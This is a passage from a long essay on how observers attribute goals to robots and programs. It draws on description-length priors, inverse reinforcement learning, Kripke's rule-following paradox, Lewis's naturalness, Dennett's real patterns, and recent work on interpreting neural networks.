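Neither limit depends on how long the observer watches. With the earlier figures of 5 bits for the contrived function's instruction and 500 bits for the planner, and equal prior odds, the probability that a stone is an agent never falls below 1/33, or about 3%. For an observer whose language needed 12 bits for the same instruction, the probability could fall to 1/4,097. The two observers would make the same predictions about the stone but could disagree forever about how likely it is to be a device. So the vanishing bias that Orseau and colleagues describe applies to predictions but need not apply to classification, which is the purpose of their method.

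Evidence can still raise the odds that a complicated system is an agent to 2^500 to one, so the method loses almost none of its strength for a system like AlphaGo. However, it can provide only weak evidence that something isn't an agent.

The derivation requires a planner that a program can run. No program can compute the actions of an ideal agent such as AIXI, so there is no b for these agents, and there may be no device that reproduces their behavior.

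It also requires agents that can be as random, or as deterministic, as a device. The grid-world formula averages over all error rates, so it gives a faultless run of T steps a probability of at most 1/(T + 1) under any goal. The odds in favor of the device can then keep growing, but only in proportion to T. With a = 5, they are at most about 3,200 to one after 100 steps and 32 million to one after a million. Giving error-free agents a fixed weight of their own stops this growth. A weight of 1/50, for example, would keep the limit at 1,600 to one. Orseau and colleagues give them that weight in the version that lets goals change, but its switching prior takes up to log2(T + 1) bits even when the goal never changes, so the limit can still grow with T.

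Now suppose a device goes north 70% of the time and east 30%. If errors fall evenly on the remaining directions, the best single goal treats north and east as equally good and needs 1 bit per move, while the device description needs 0.88 bits. Summing over all goals closes most of this gap, because some goals encode the actual moves efficiently. The remaining gap grows at most roughly as the logarithm of the number of moves. With Boltzmann noise, the reward log π, where π is the device's probability of each move, reproduces those probabilities exactly, and the gap is again bounded by a constant.

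### Confidence in the wrong goal

More evidence can favor the true goal only if that goal is among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the observer becomes increasingly certain of whichever goal predicts the behavior in the fewest bits per step.

Suppose a robot values a fast charger ten times as much as a slow one, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. It chooses the fast charger when it is at most three steps farther away than the slow one, and the slow charger otherwise. An observer assumes that each step of delay reduces the value by only 10%. The observer must conclude that the robot values the fast charger more than 1.37 times as much as the slow one, because it accepts three extra steps, but less than 1.52 times as much, because it refuses four. A value of 1.45 fits the robot's choices at every distance.

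The mistake leaves no unexplained deviations that might make the observer suspicious. Varying the distance creates a new environment each time, but it doesn't expose the mistake either. Giving the robot a choice between the slow charger and an even chance of the fast one, with both options equally close, would expose it. The robot will take the gamble, and the observer will have predicted that it would choose the slow charger.

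*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows which wrong assumptions about an agent's behavior are harmless. If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, no error in that assumption is harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise can be wrong in more ways. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if, in each state, the real agent sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. But it ranks all other policies correctly only if the observer's sole error is about how reliable the agent is.

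Small errors in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, partly because of potential shaping. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the robot's is 0.91. Shaping terms that cancel at 0.90 leave a remainder of 0.01 × v(s′) on every move at 0.91, and v can be arbitrarily large. If v is 1,000 for the tile at the door, the inferred reward contains a hidden bonus of 10 points for each arrival there. An assistant that planned with this reward and the correct discount factor might take the robot to the door repeatedly.

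### Goals that change

The guarantee that a prior stops mattering within 120 steps assumes that the robot keeps the same goal for at least that long. If the goal changes, the observer can infer little about the new goal from evidence for the old one, and has to gather enough new evidence to outweigh the prior again.

Under the switching prior, encoding a change at step 1,000 takes about 10 bits, plus the bits that name the new goal. If the name takes 30 bits and the new goal saves 0.25 bits per step, the observer needs 160 steps to recognize it. If a robot pursued each such goal for only 100 steps, the goal would change before the observer could recognize it, and a record of a million steps would be no better than one of a thousand for identifying the current goal.

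The merging theorem does not apply to a robot like this either. The observer assumes the chance of a switch at step t is about 1/t and therefore expects about 13 changes in the first million steps, but the robot makes 10,000. An observer who assumes a constant rate of change would better predict how often the goal changes, but would still be slow to identify each new goal.

If the goal changes in a regular pattern, the observer can learn the pattern. "The charger by day and the door by night" is a single goal with a schedule. It takes more bits to state than either half, but it saves more bits each day, so it eventually gives a shorter description than recording each change separately. If the changes have no pattern, the observer has to identify each new goal from the few moves that serve it, and the prior matters as much each time as it did at the start.

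## Simplicity as an answer to skepticism about meaning

The problem of choosing between goals that predict the same behavior has a counterpart in the philosophy of language. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word when everything the person has said and done fits another meaning equally well. Kripke rejects the obvious reply that the simpler meaning is the right one, for a reason that also applies to goals.

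### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Your real threshold is higher, but everyone has one.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic objects that until today you used "plus" to mean quus, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines as the sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the skeptic is right, you should have answered 5 to keep using the word as before. Even if you had done all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, your answers would fit both plus and quus.

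The skeptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but questions whether there is any fact about which function you meant by "plus", not only how you can be sure of it. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a handout from a philosophy course, stresses that a search through your whole mental history finds no fact that consists in your meaning plus rather than quus. Kowalenko (2003) writes in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that, on this view, even an omniscient God could not know which function you meant, because there would be nothing to know.

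The argument applies beyond arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* moves between rules, words and thoughts, since the same doubt arises about anything that has content. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* applies it to a man who says "I love Sarah" for the first time. Perhaps he has always used "love" to mean "quove", where to quove is to hate Sarah and love everyone else. Goals have content too, so the doubt extends to them. In December, nothing the corner robot has done distinguishes wanting the charger from wanting the choor.

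### Kripke's answer to the simplicity reply

Quus needs a special clause for large numbers that plus doesn't need. If that clause takes 20 bits and both functions fit the observed answers exactly, plus is about a million times as probable as quus.

Kripke answers with a comparison to electrons. We can't observe electrons directly, so we accept that they exist because this gives simple explanations of what we do observe. A being who could see electrons wouldn't need simplicity, which only helps limited observers find a fact that is already there. The skeptic about meaning denies that there is any fact about which function you meant, so even a being who could see everything would not see it. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses that already have content, but it can't give them content. For example, odds of a million to one that you meant plus make sense only if meaning plus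 is something that could be the case.

This answer refutes anyone who appeals only to simplicity, but it doesn't by itself show that there is no fact about what you meant. Kripke argues for that by examining the candidates for such a fact and rejecting them. If he was wrong to reject one of them, simplicity could be evidence for it.

An observer can use a simplicity prior to predict that a robot will drive to the charger in January, and that prediction is true or false whatever anyone thinks about wanting. The claim that the robot wants the charger is harder to interpret if the observer means it to go beyond any prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward predict the same behavior as the sensible pair in every situation, so an observer who calls the sensible pair more probable has to explain what would make it the true one.

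*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the skeptic's argument against the idea that a language model can learn what words mean from how people use them. Patterns of use can explain why a model behaves correctly on text close to its training data, but they don't justify expecting an expression to keep the same meaning arbitrarily far from that data. A tester can check any particular sum by asking the model, but there will always be larger numbers that nobody has tried.

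The handout points out that Kripke's answer addresses realists, who think that a good theory describes something real. An observer can avoid it by being an instrumentalist, treating theories as tools for organizing observations and preferring simple ones without calling them true. MacDermott and colleagues can defend their goal-directedness score in this way. But the handout adds that the instrumentalist's view of reality is not very different from the skeptic's. If the score is only a tool, it isn't a fact about what the system wants.

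Kripke's own solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, also denies that there is a fact about what someone means. We are entitled to say that someone means plus if they meet the conditions under which our community says so, and the idea of following a rule has no content for a person considered in isolation. Applied to goals, this would settle the dispute over the choor by custom, since nobody has a practice of attributing choor-seeking. It would give less guidance about an unfamiliar machine, for which no custom exists.

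### Later attempts to find the fact

The missing fact might be a disposition. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have answered 125, which seems to show that you meant plus. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone gets 20 of 1,000 sums wrong, their answers fit both addition with 20 mistakes and a strange function for which all 1,000 answers are correct. To say that the person is disposed to add, we have to set the mistakes aside.

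Kowalenko argues that this is a kind of curve-fitting, like drawing a smooth line near scattered points and treating their distances from it as error. Simplicity then helps to decide which disposition the person has, although it was supposed to be evidence of a disposition the person already had. A two-part code raises the same problem, because the observer calls a move a deviation only after choosing a goal. Kowalenko doubts that natural science offers a way out of this circle, since scientific laws involve similar idealizations.

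The philosopher Scott Soames thinks that Kripke's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "determine", an objection Speaks (2008) explains in *Some more proposed solutions to the skeptical paradox*. Kripke may have shown that nobody can deduce what a person means from facts about the person's brain and behavior, but those facts could still fix the meaning. In the same way, a robot's construction could fix its goal even if no observer could deduce the goal from it. Speaks asks whether the connection between such facts and meaning could be a brute fact or would need an explanation.

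In the chapter *Other responses* (2006), Martin Kusch argues that two ways of defending the simplicity reply fail. One is to find fault with Kripke's argument against it, and the other is to develop new versions of it. The best-known related view is David Lewis's, which makes simplicity part of the explanation that Speaks asks for.

### Lewis's eligibility constraint

Lewis developed his proposal in response to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that if we may assign things to words however we like, almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true. So if the correct interpretation of our words were whichever one makes our best theory true, that theory could hardly be false. Lewis concludes in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that something besides our own words and thoughts must limit which interpretations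 are acceptable.

Lewis's candidate is the naturalness of the things and properties that an interpretation assigns. He holds that any collection of possible things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, but that only a few properties mark real similarities. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. A more natural property is more eligible, meaning better suited to be what a word or thought is about. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligibility and fit, where fit includes things like making our beliefs come out true.

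Lewis counts the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions that connects them to these. The chains for cats and puddles are long, but the chain for an arbitrary collection of objects would be far longer. Lewis ranks the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. The "color" of quarks is more natural than the property of being a cat, but people had a word for cats long before they had one for quark color, because the interpretation that makes the best sense of their talk overall has them discussing cats.

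This comes close to a description language fixed by the world. The length of a definition corresponds to the bits that state a goal, and the lack of fit corresponds to the deviation term. On Lewis's account, the laws of nature are the regularities in the best system of truths, one that is simple but still informative. He had also noticed that an unrestricted language can make any system look simple. For any system, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system holds and to nothing elsewhere, which reduces the whole system to the axiom "everything is F". Lewis therefore allows only words for perfectly natural properties in the starting vocabulary. He adds that saying what makes a formulation simple remains a difficult, unsolved problem.

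A two-part code gives a bit spent describing the goal the same weight as a bit spent describing deviations from it, while Lewis says that the trade-off between eligibility and fit is vague. He accepts that this leaves moderate indeterminacy about what our words refer to.

Putnam objects that constraints of this kind are "just more theory". If we add the sentence "our words refer to eligible things" to our theory, a perverse interpretation can make that sentence true too, by reinterpreting "eligible". Lewis answers that an interpretation must actually assign eligible things to our words, not just make that sentence true. The skeptic can keep asking what fixes the meaning of each new word in the answer, but Lewis thinks a correct account of reference may still lose a debate of this kind.

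### Wanting and believing

Lewis applies the same constraint to thoughts, where it bears directly on goals. In his simplified model, an interpretation of a person assigns a probability and a desirability to every possible world. The interpretation fits if it makes the person's behavior at least as good a choice as any alternative, whatever evidence the person receives. Lewis shows that many bizarre interpretations fit.

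Suppose a woman donates to a distant hospital and will never learn what it does with the money. Two interpretations explain her donation, if not donating has a value of zero under both:

| If she donates | Sensible interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital helps its patients | probability 0.9, desirability +10 | probability 0.1, desirability −10 |
| The hospital harms its patients | probability 0.1, desirability −10 | probability 0.9, desirability +10 |
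| Expected value of donating | 8 | 8 |

Under the swapped interpretation, she thinks the hospital probably harms its patients, and she wants it to. Her evidence and behavior are the same in both kinds of world, so moving the pairs of numbers between them never changes how well the interpretation fits her behavior. The mistake about her beliefs cancels the mistake about her desires, much as a negated planner cancels a negated reward.

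Lewis excludes such interpretations with principles of charity, which presume that people have attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. One of these principles favors eligible contents. Lewis compares a basic desire for long life with a perverse alternative, the desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Both desires would lead someone who knows they were born on a Tuesday to take the same precautions, but the principle presumes that the person wants long life.

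He treats quus in the same way. Quus is less natural than plus because it is "worse by a disjunction", so a person whose states fit both intends to add. A person can still intend to quadd, but only if something positive favors that interpretation. For example, someone might explicitly decide to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and that decision would fit badly with the interpretation that they intend to add.

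According to Lewis, having a certain content consists in being assigned it by the interpretation that scores best, and eligibility is part of the score. The presumption in favor of natural properties is therefore part of what determines content, not a discovery that human minds happen to prefer those properties or a guess that we make about each other without evidence. He compares this with his account of laws, on which a regularity is a law because it belongs to the best system, and membership in the system isn't just evidence of some further fact that makes it a law.

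Kripke's answer therefore doesn't work against Lewis. Kripke asked which fact simplicity is evidence for, but on Lewis's account simplicity is part of what makes up the fact.

### Objections to eligibility

*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, by the philosopher Robert Williams, gives an example of an interpretation that the eligibility constraint is meant to exclude. In it, "charger" refers to the door, "door" refers to the charger, and "is in the corner" applies to whatever trades places with a thing in the corner. The sentence "the charger is in the corner" is still true in exactly the same circumstances, although its words refer to the wrong things. Eligibility counts against this interpretation because the new meaning of "is in the corner" needs a longer definition.

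Williams (2005) defends the eligibility proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc but argues that it has severe limitations. One problem is that a simple interpretation can be badly wrong. For any ordinary consistent theory, logicians can construct an interpretation on which all its words are about numbers and all its sentences are true. The definitions are about as long as a statement of the theory plus some arithmetic, whereas definitions of every ordinary word in terms of mass and charge could be much longer. In that case, the numerical interpretation would fit the theory perfectly and score better on eligibility than the correct one, even though people who talk about their cats are not talking about numbers.

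In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson replies that Williams's challenges don't affect Lewis's theory, correctly interpreted. He considers the slogan that meaning is use plus naturalness only a rough guide to that theory. Lewis's account of thought supplies one possible reply to the numerical interpretation. It requires, for example, that round things typically cause any state we interpret as seeing something round. Numbers don't cause anything, so an interpretation on which the state is about numbers fails the test of fit before we consider eligibility.

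Schwarz goes further in *Against magnetism*. Magnetism is the view that use and naturalness together determine what words mean, as if natural properties attracted our words. Schwarz finds no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed it, and argues that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons to reject it. *Putnam's Paradox* seems to state the view outright, but Lewis says there that he is adopting Putnam's focus on language for the sake of argument and would rather start with thought. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride later claimed to have decisive evidence that Lewis held the view, and in *Lewis on magnetism* Schwarz explains why he remains unconvinced. This dispute is mainly about the meaning of words. The passages relevant to goals are those where Lewis applies eligibility to desires, and there he calls it a constitutive constraint.

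Even if the constraint is correct, it is hard to see how anyone could apply it. Schwarz's *Reference Magnetism* considers a word that has a definite meaning even though the facts about use and causation fit several candidate meanings. Someone who knew all those facts would still not know what the word meant. Likewise, to tell which goal the robot has, an observer who knew everything about its behavior would still need to know which properties are natural.

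Lewis answers that physicists discover the natural properties together with the laws. For example, they found that neutrinos are not all alike, by which Lewis means that some natural property distinguishes them. But physics provides only the starting vocabulary. Nobody has written out a definition of a charger in terms of mass and charge, so observers have to compare definitions they can't state. A definition of "choor" that mentions the charger, the door and a date is longer than the definition of "charger" it contains, but "choor" might have a shorter one.

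Speaks asks whether addition is clearly more natural than quaddition, and whether redness is more natural than a color very slightly different from it. A question much like the one about color arises for goals. A target of 20 degrees is no easier to define than a target of 20.5, so eligibility doesn't help us decide which target a thermostat has, but we can tell from its behavior.

Other critics reject the ranking itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their worry that naturalness projects human concerns onto the world. They think green differs from grue only in relations like "we can express it more briefly", which would have been different if our interests had been. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's accounts of laws and reference without perfectly natural properties. Such an account still has to choose a vocabulary in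 which to measure simplicity, so it faces the same choice between the charger language and the choor language.

### Evidence for a goal or part of having one

One claim is that if a goal gives a short description of a system, that is evidence that the system has the goal. Another is that giving the best short description is part of what it is for the system to have the goal. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences, and the arguments for one don't carry over to the other.

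Converting bits into odds treats simplicity as evidence, so the odds must be about some fact. Kripke's argument is not a problem if that fact is the robot's future behavior, or a state inside the robot that an engineer could identify independently. But an observer who means some other fact about what the robot wants needs to explain what that fact is.

Observers who treat simplicity as evidence can also discover that their language misled them, as the observer who uses the choor language does in January. If simplicity in an observer's own language helped make it true that the robot had a goal, no such correction would come in January in cases where two goals always predict the same moves. Each observer would be right by their own standard, and the robot would have one goal relative to each language. Lewis needs an objective ranking of properties to avoid this result, so people who doubt the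 ranking can't simply adopt his conclusion.

Lewis's view also gives no obvious reason to weigh one bit of a goal's length equally with one bit of fit. The equal weighting follows from Bayes's rule if a goal's length represents its prior probability. But if length helps determine what the goal is, there is no prior probability for it to represent, and we still have to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler goal.

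Eligibility also does not settle some of the hardest choices. "The hospital harms its patients" is about as easy to define as "the hospital helps its patients", and arriving late is no harder to define than arriving early. Lewis excludes the malicious donor with the rest of his principles of charity, which concern what would be reasonable for someone with her life. These principles play the same role as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to add. They are much easier to apply to a human being than to a machine such as a robot, because a machine's history gives us little idea of what would be reasonable for it to want.

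Another difficulty is deciding how much behavior to count. Suppose the robot that goes around black floor runs out of battery after 20 moves. Two of those moves were deviations, one of them at the black strip. A clause about black floor would save about 5 bits but take 12 to state, so the observer leaves it out. That is sensible as a judgment about evidence, because 20 moves are too few to tell whether the robot avoids black floor. But if the best trade-off determined which goals the robot actually had, this robot would not want to avoid black floor, while an identical robot with a fresh battery would.

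Lewis avoids this by also considering what the subject would do at other times and in other circumstances. But the number of such circumstances is unlimited, so if they all count equally, even a slight advantage in fit eventually outweighs any difference in length. Eligibility would then decide only between goals that fit equally well, and every regular detour would count in favor of the clause about black floor, even if a faulty sensor caused it.

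## Whether a compressing goal matters once the mechanism is known

An engineer who has the corner robot's program and circuit diagram, along with a floor plan, can predict every move the robot will make without attributing a goal to it, and attributing one would not make her predictions more accurate. If attributing goals only helps people who don't know how a system works, it is just a convenience.

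Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern can be real even for someone who has no use for it. In his simplest example, a program prints frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and the program adds random errors. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but "five bars, with the following exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The bars are therefore real even if someone has the complete list of dots and doesn't need to mention them. In the same way, the engineer's list of predicted moves contains a pattern that "it heads for the charger" describes.

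### A chess player made of cells

Dennett tries the idea on a world whose physics we know completely, John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if two of its eight neighbors are on, turns on if three are, and otherwise turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every later state of the grid without error.

Some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predicting what they will do is quick, but the predictions can be wrong because stray debris can break them. One could in principle build a computer from such parts, and it could play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would cover about 10^13 cells, which would need a screen three kilometers wide at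 a millimeter per cell.

An observer who applies the rule has to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to predict one chess move. That is about 10^18 updates, which would take about 30 years at a billion updates per second. An observer who recognizes the system as a chess player can often predict the move by working out the best one in her head.

The rule and the starting arrangement generate the grid's entire history, so adding "it wants to checkmate" does little to shorten a description of the grid. The goal does greatly shorten a record of the chess moves, but that record leaves out nearly everything about the cells. To apply the goal to the grid, an observer needs a key that matches groups of cells to moves. On Millhouse's (2021) account, a physical system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program, here the key, can faithfully interpret the system as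 having that pattern. An observer could also read a stone as playing chess, but only with a key that contained the whole game. This test requires some knowledge of the mechanism, unlike a test based on moves alone.

### The Martians

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict people by tracking particles, as an engineer predicts a thermostat, and never needed to mention beliefs and desires. Whether we have beliefs and desires might then seem to depend on who is watching.

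Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would miss a real pattern.

He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch a Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone, ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and every touch of the brakes along the way, and can't understand how the human managed it with so little information. He points out a flaw in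 his own story, which is that the Martian treats his opponent as someone who makes predictions and wants to win, so he already has the concepts he was supposed to do without.

### Error rates and rival patterns

The criterion in *Real Patterns* limits how many errors a pattern can contain and still be real. Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe the bars and state the error rate. If 25% of the dots are wrong, specifying the exceptions takes about 730 bits. The full description is then about 770 bits, shorter than the 900-bit listing of every dot, so the bars are real. Once about 38% of the dots are wrong, the description is longer than the listing. At 50% no pattern is left, even though the same program printed the frame. Dennett accepts this because he thinks there is something contradictory about a pattern that nobody could detect even in principle.

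The limit also depends on sample size. In a frame of 90,000 dots, the bars would count as real until about 49% of the dots were wrong. With 40% wrong, the bars would count as real in the large frame but not in the small one, so the criterion describes the sample more than the process that produced it.

Someone using a pattern has to choose between a simple one with many errors and a complicated one with few. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Suppose Jones expects plain bars and is wrong a third of the time, while Brown has found order in Jones's errors and is wrong only 5% of the time. At even odds, if each man always bets the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest, Brown doubles his about every 1.4 bets and Jones about every 12. Brown's money grows faster unless each of his predictions takes about nine times as long to work out. Description length alone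 would favor Brown's pattern on any long record, so Jones needs a measure that also counts the time spent on predictions.

Dennett makes a more radical claim about two interpretations that do equally well. Brown and Jones now interpret a woman named Ella. They agree on most of what she believes and wants, but they sometimes make different predictions, and each treats his own failures as noise. They may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even about whether she will take her own life. If each is right about as often, and nothing predicts when either will be right, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one account of her the true one. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but those scales never disagree about the temperature, while Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do.

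Counting bits can make one of two equally accurate interpretations look far better than the other. Suppose that each interpretation is assigned a 10% error rate and that they have disagreed on 100 yes-or-no predictions. Each correct prediction gains log2(0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits on the rival. If each interpretation had an even chance of being right every time, a split of 55 to 45 would be unremarkable, but it gives one of them a lead of 32 bits, or odds of billions to one. Over a longer record, the lead may pass to the other. Bayes's rule gives such extreme odds because it assumes that one of the candidates is true.

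The criterion also counts too many patterns as real. The charger goal shortened the record of the broken wall-following robot's moves from 200 bits to 186.3, so by this criterion it is a real pattern in those moves, even though the robot would drive the same laps with no charger in the room. McAllister, a philosopher of science, raises a similar problem for scientific data. Data contain many patterns, but on one influential view the world contains relatively few phenomena, so scientists need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Dennett can answer that many patterns are real at once, but then being a real pattern isn't enough to make something the robot's goal.

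### What a goal does for a fully informed observer

A goal might still be useful to someone who knows the whole mechanism. It could shorten the calculations needed for predictions, extend predictions to changes that nobody has observed, help compare systems that work differently, or explain what they do. How useful it is depends partly on whether the observer has enough computing power to run the mechanism.

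Someone who knows a system's mechanism and has unlimited computing power can't predict it more accurately by using a goal. The goal only shortens the description she would give someone else. With limited computing power, she may be unable to predict anything without the goal, as with the chess player built in the Game of Life. You can easily predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it is hopeless to do so by following photons to his eyes and signals to his muscles. Dennett grants that predictions from physics take precedence over predictions from goals when the two conflict. But predictions from physics take far more computation and don't carry over as easily to other systems.

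An observer with unlimited computing power again doesn't need the goal to predict how the robot would respond to changes that nobody has observed, because she can simulate it in every possible room. The goal could even mislead her, as with the robot whose faulty sensor made it seem to avoid black floor.

An observer with limited computing power can't check every room. If each of 40 tiles can be free or blocked, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, layouts. The goal gives her one rule for predicting what the robot does in all of them, and she can test that rule by simulating the mechanism. If the rule holds in 300 layouts chosen at random, she can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of all layouts. The robot might still do something else in up to about 10 billion of them.

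Even an observer with unlimited computing power needs a way to describe what different systems have in common. Suppose a robot on wheels and a robot on legs both go to the charger. Their motors and programs have little in common, so a perfect account of each doesn't state what they share. Similarly, the Martian, with unlimited computing power, could simulate every way of ordering 500 shares and find that the market reacts the same way, but he would still have to group those cases together. He could group cases without mentioning desires. For example, "ends up at the charger from every starting tile" groups the two robots as well as "wants the charger" does. He needs a description of outcomes, and attributing a goal is one way to give it. An observer with limited computing power gains more from attributing a goal, because it lets her apply what she learned about one robot to another that she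 hasn't simulated.

We learn from a good explanation which changes would have made a difference. Dennett asks what happens when a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window in New York, and then in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the color of the lettering does. An observer with unlimited computing power could discover this by simulating every sign, and her results would amount to a description of what people believe and want. An observer with limited computing power can use those beliefs and desires to choose which signs to simulate. But if she attributes the wrong goal to a system, such as keeping off black floor, she might vary the floor and never the sensor.

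### The case for putting mechanism first

Some philosophers think that the processes inside a system determine what it believes or wants, and that compressing its behavior gives at most a clue. On Dennett's account, Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behavior also exists, more cleanly, in the structures of the brain. Dennett answers with a second set of frames, made by a program that scatters black dots around five centers and then repeatedly sets small groups of dots to their majority color, which gradually sharpens the edges into bars. No perfect bars existed beforehand, but it is still reasonable to describe the result as bars.

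Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than the one we now use that people will stop explaining each other by beliefs. Dennett agrees that a more detailed description would predict more of what explanations by belief leave as noise. But he thinks it might be hardly shorter than a full listing of the data, and too cumbersome for most people to want to use.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behavior is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine whose makers have written out a table of every conversation, up to some length, in which one speaker always replies sensibly. The machine finds a conversation that begins with the remarks so far and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would,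 but he concludes that it has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument and locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behavior, not its processing.

Suppose one robot plans its route to the charger, and another looks up each move in a table that covers every layout of the room. The two always move alike, so describing them as trying to reach the charger shortens the records of their moves equally. But if an engineer changes the planner's stored target, it goes somewhere else in every layout, while changing an entry in the table changes one move in one layout. Examining the mechanism can therefore show whether any single part of the robot corresponds to the goal, which the moves alone can't show.

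An observer can sometimes rule out a lookup table by its size alone, without looking inside the device. A table for a conversation with 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns would need about 10^60 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so a device of ordinary size that holds such a conversation can't be using one. The robot's table would take only about 11 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so an observer would have to look inside to rule it out.

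#### Reading the code still takes interpretation

Knowing a program's mechanism doesn't always reveal its motive. Armstrong and Mindermann use two poker algorithms that make the same call from opposite motives. In a simple pair of this kind, each program could compute a number v from the cards, multiply it by a stored weight w, and call if the product is positive. In one program, v is +40 and w is +1, so it seems to expect to gain 40 chips and to want them. In the other, v is −40 and w is −1, so it seems to expect to lose 40 chips and to want to lose them, perhaps as a favor to a friend.

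The engineer can read both numbers in the second program and still not know its motive, because v may stand for an expected loss. The program would then expect a loss of −40 chips, a gain of 40, and the weight of −1 would mean it dislikes losses. It would be an ordinary player that records losses as positive numbers. The variable's name doesn't settle this, because a programmer could rename v without changing any call.

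Tracing how v depends on the cards helps in interpreting it. If v falls as the hand gets stronger, it is accurate as an expected loss and badly wrong as an expected gain. An engineer who reads it as a loss for that reason is assuming that the program's estimates are mostly right. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, since the code doesn't supply it. The reading becomes more secure if the program also uses v to set its stakes, decide when to leave the table, and answer people who ask how it expects to do.

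Dennett makes the same point about a thermostat. If it has only one sensor and one switch, its internal states could equally well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If it can also see people shivering, hear complaints, work out that it is in Winnipeg in December and buy its own fuel, fewer interpretations fit. For a system as richly connected as a person, he thinks only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

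### Goals inside trained networks

With a trained neural network, the engineer has to find the variables before she can interpret them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one reason this is hard. A network's features, the things it represents, have to share a limited number of internal channels, so large weights can connect features that never interact on real text. Someone reading the weights like a program would attribute a function to weights that have none.

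Other researchers think networks are easier to read than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He reports that in image models with improved architectures, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues find that neurons in language models have short descriptions and predictable activity. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado. Finding a goal would be harder, because researchers would have to show how a network ranks outcomes, and many neurons may contribute to that over many steps.

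Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but this had proved difficult, and it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

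These researchers are in much the same position as the Martians. They have all of a model's weights and can run the model on any input to compute its response. They still want to know what the model was "thinking", because investigations of bad behavior often depend on knowing this. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text reveals less.

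Translating a model's internal activity into words has worked better than explaining its whole mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation, a long list of numbers from inside the model, into a written explanation. The other is trained to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. According to Anthropic, researchers can't check an explanation directly because nobody knows beforehand what an activation encodes, so they judge it by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation.

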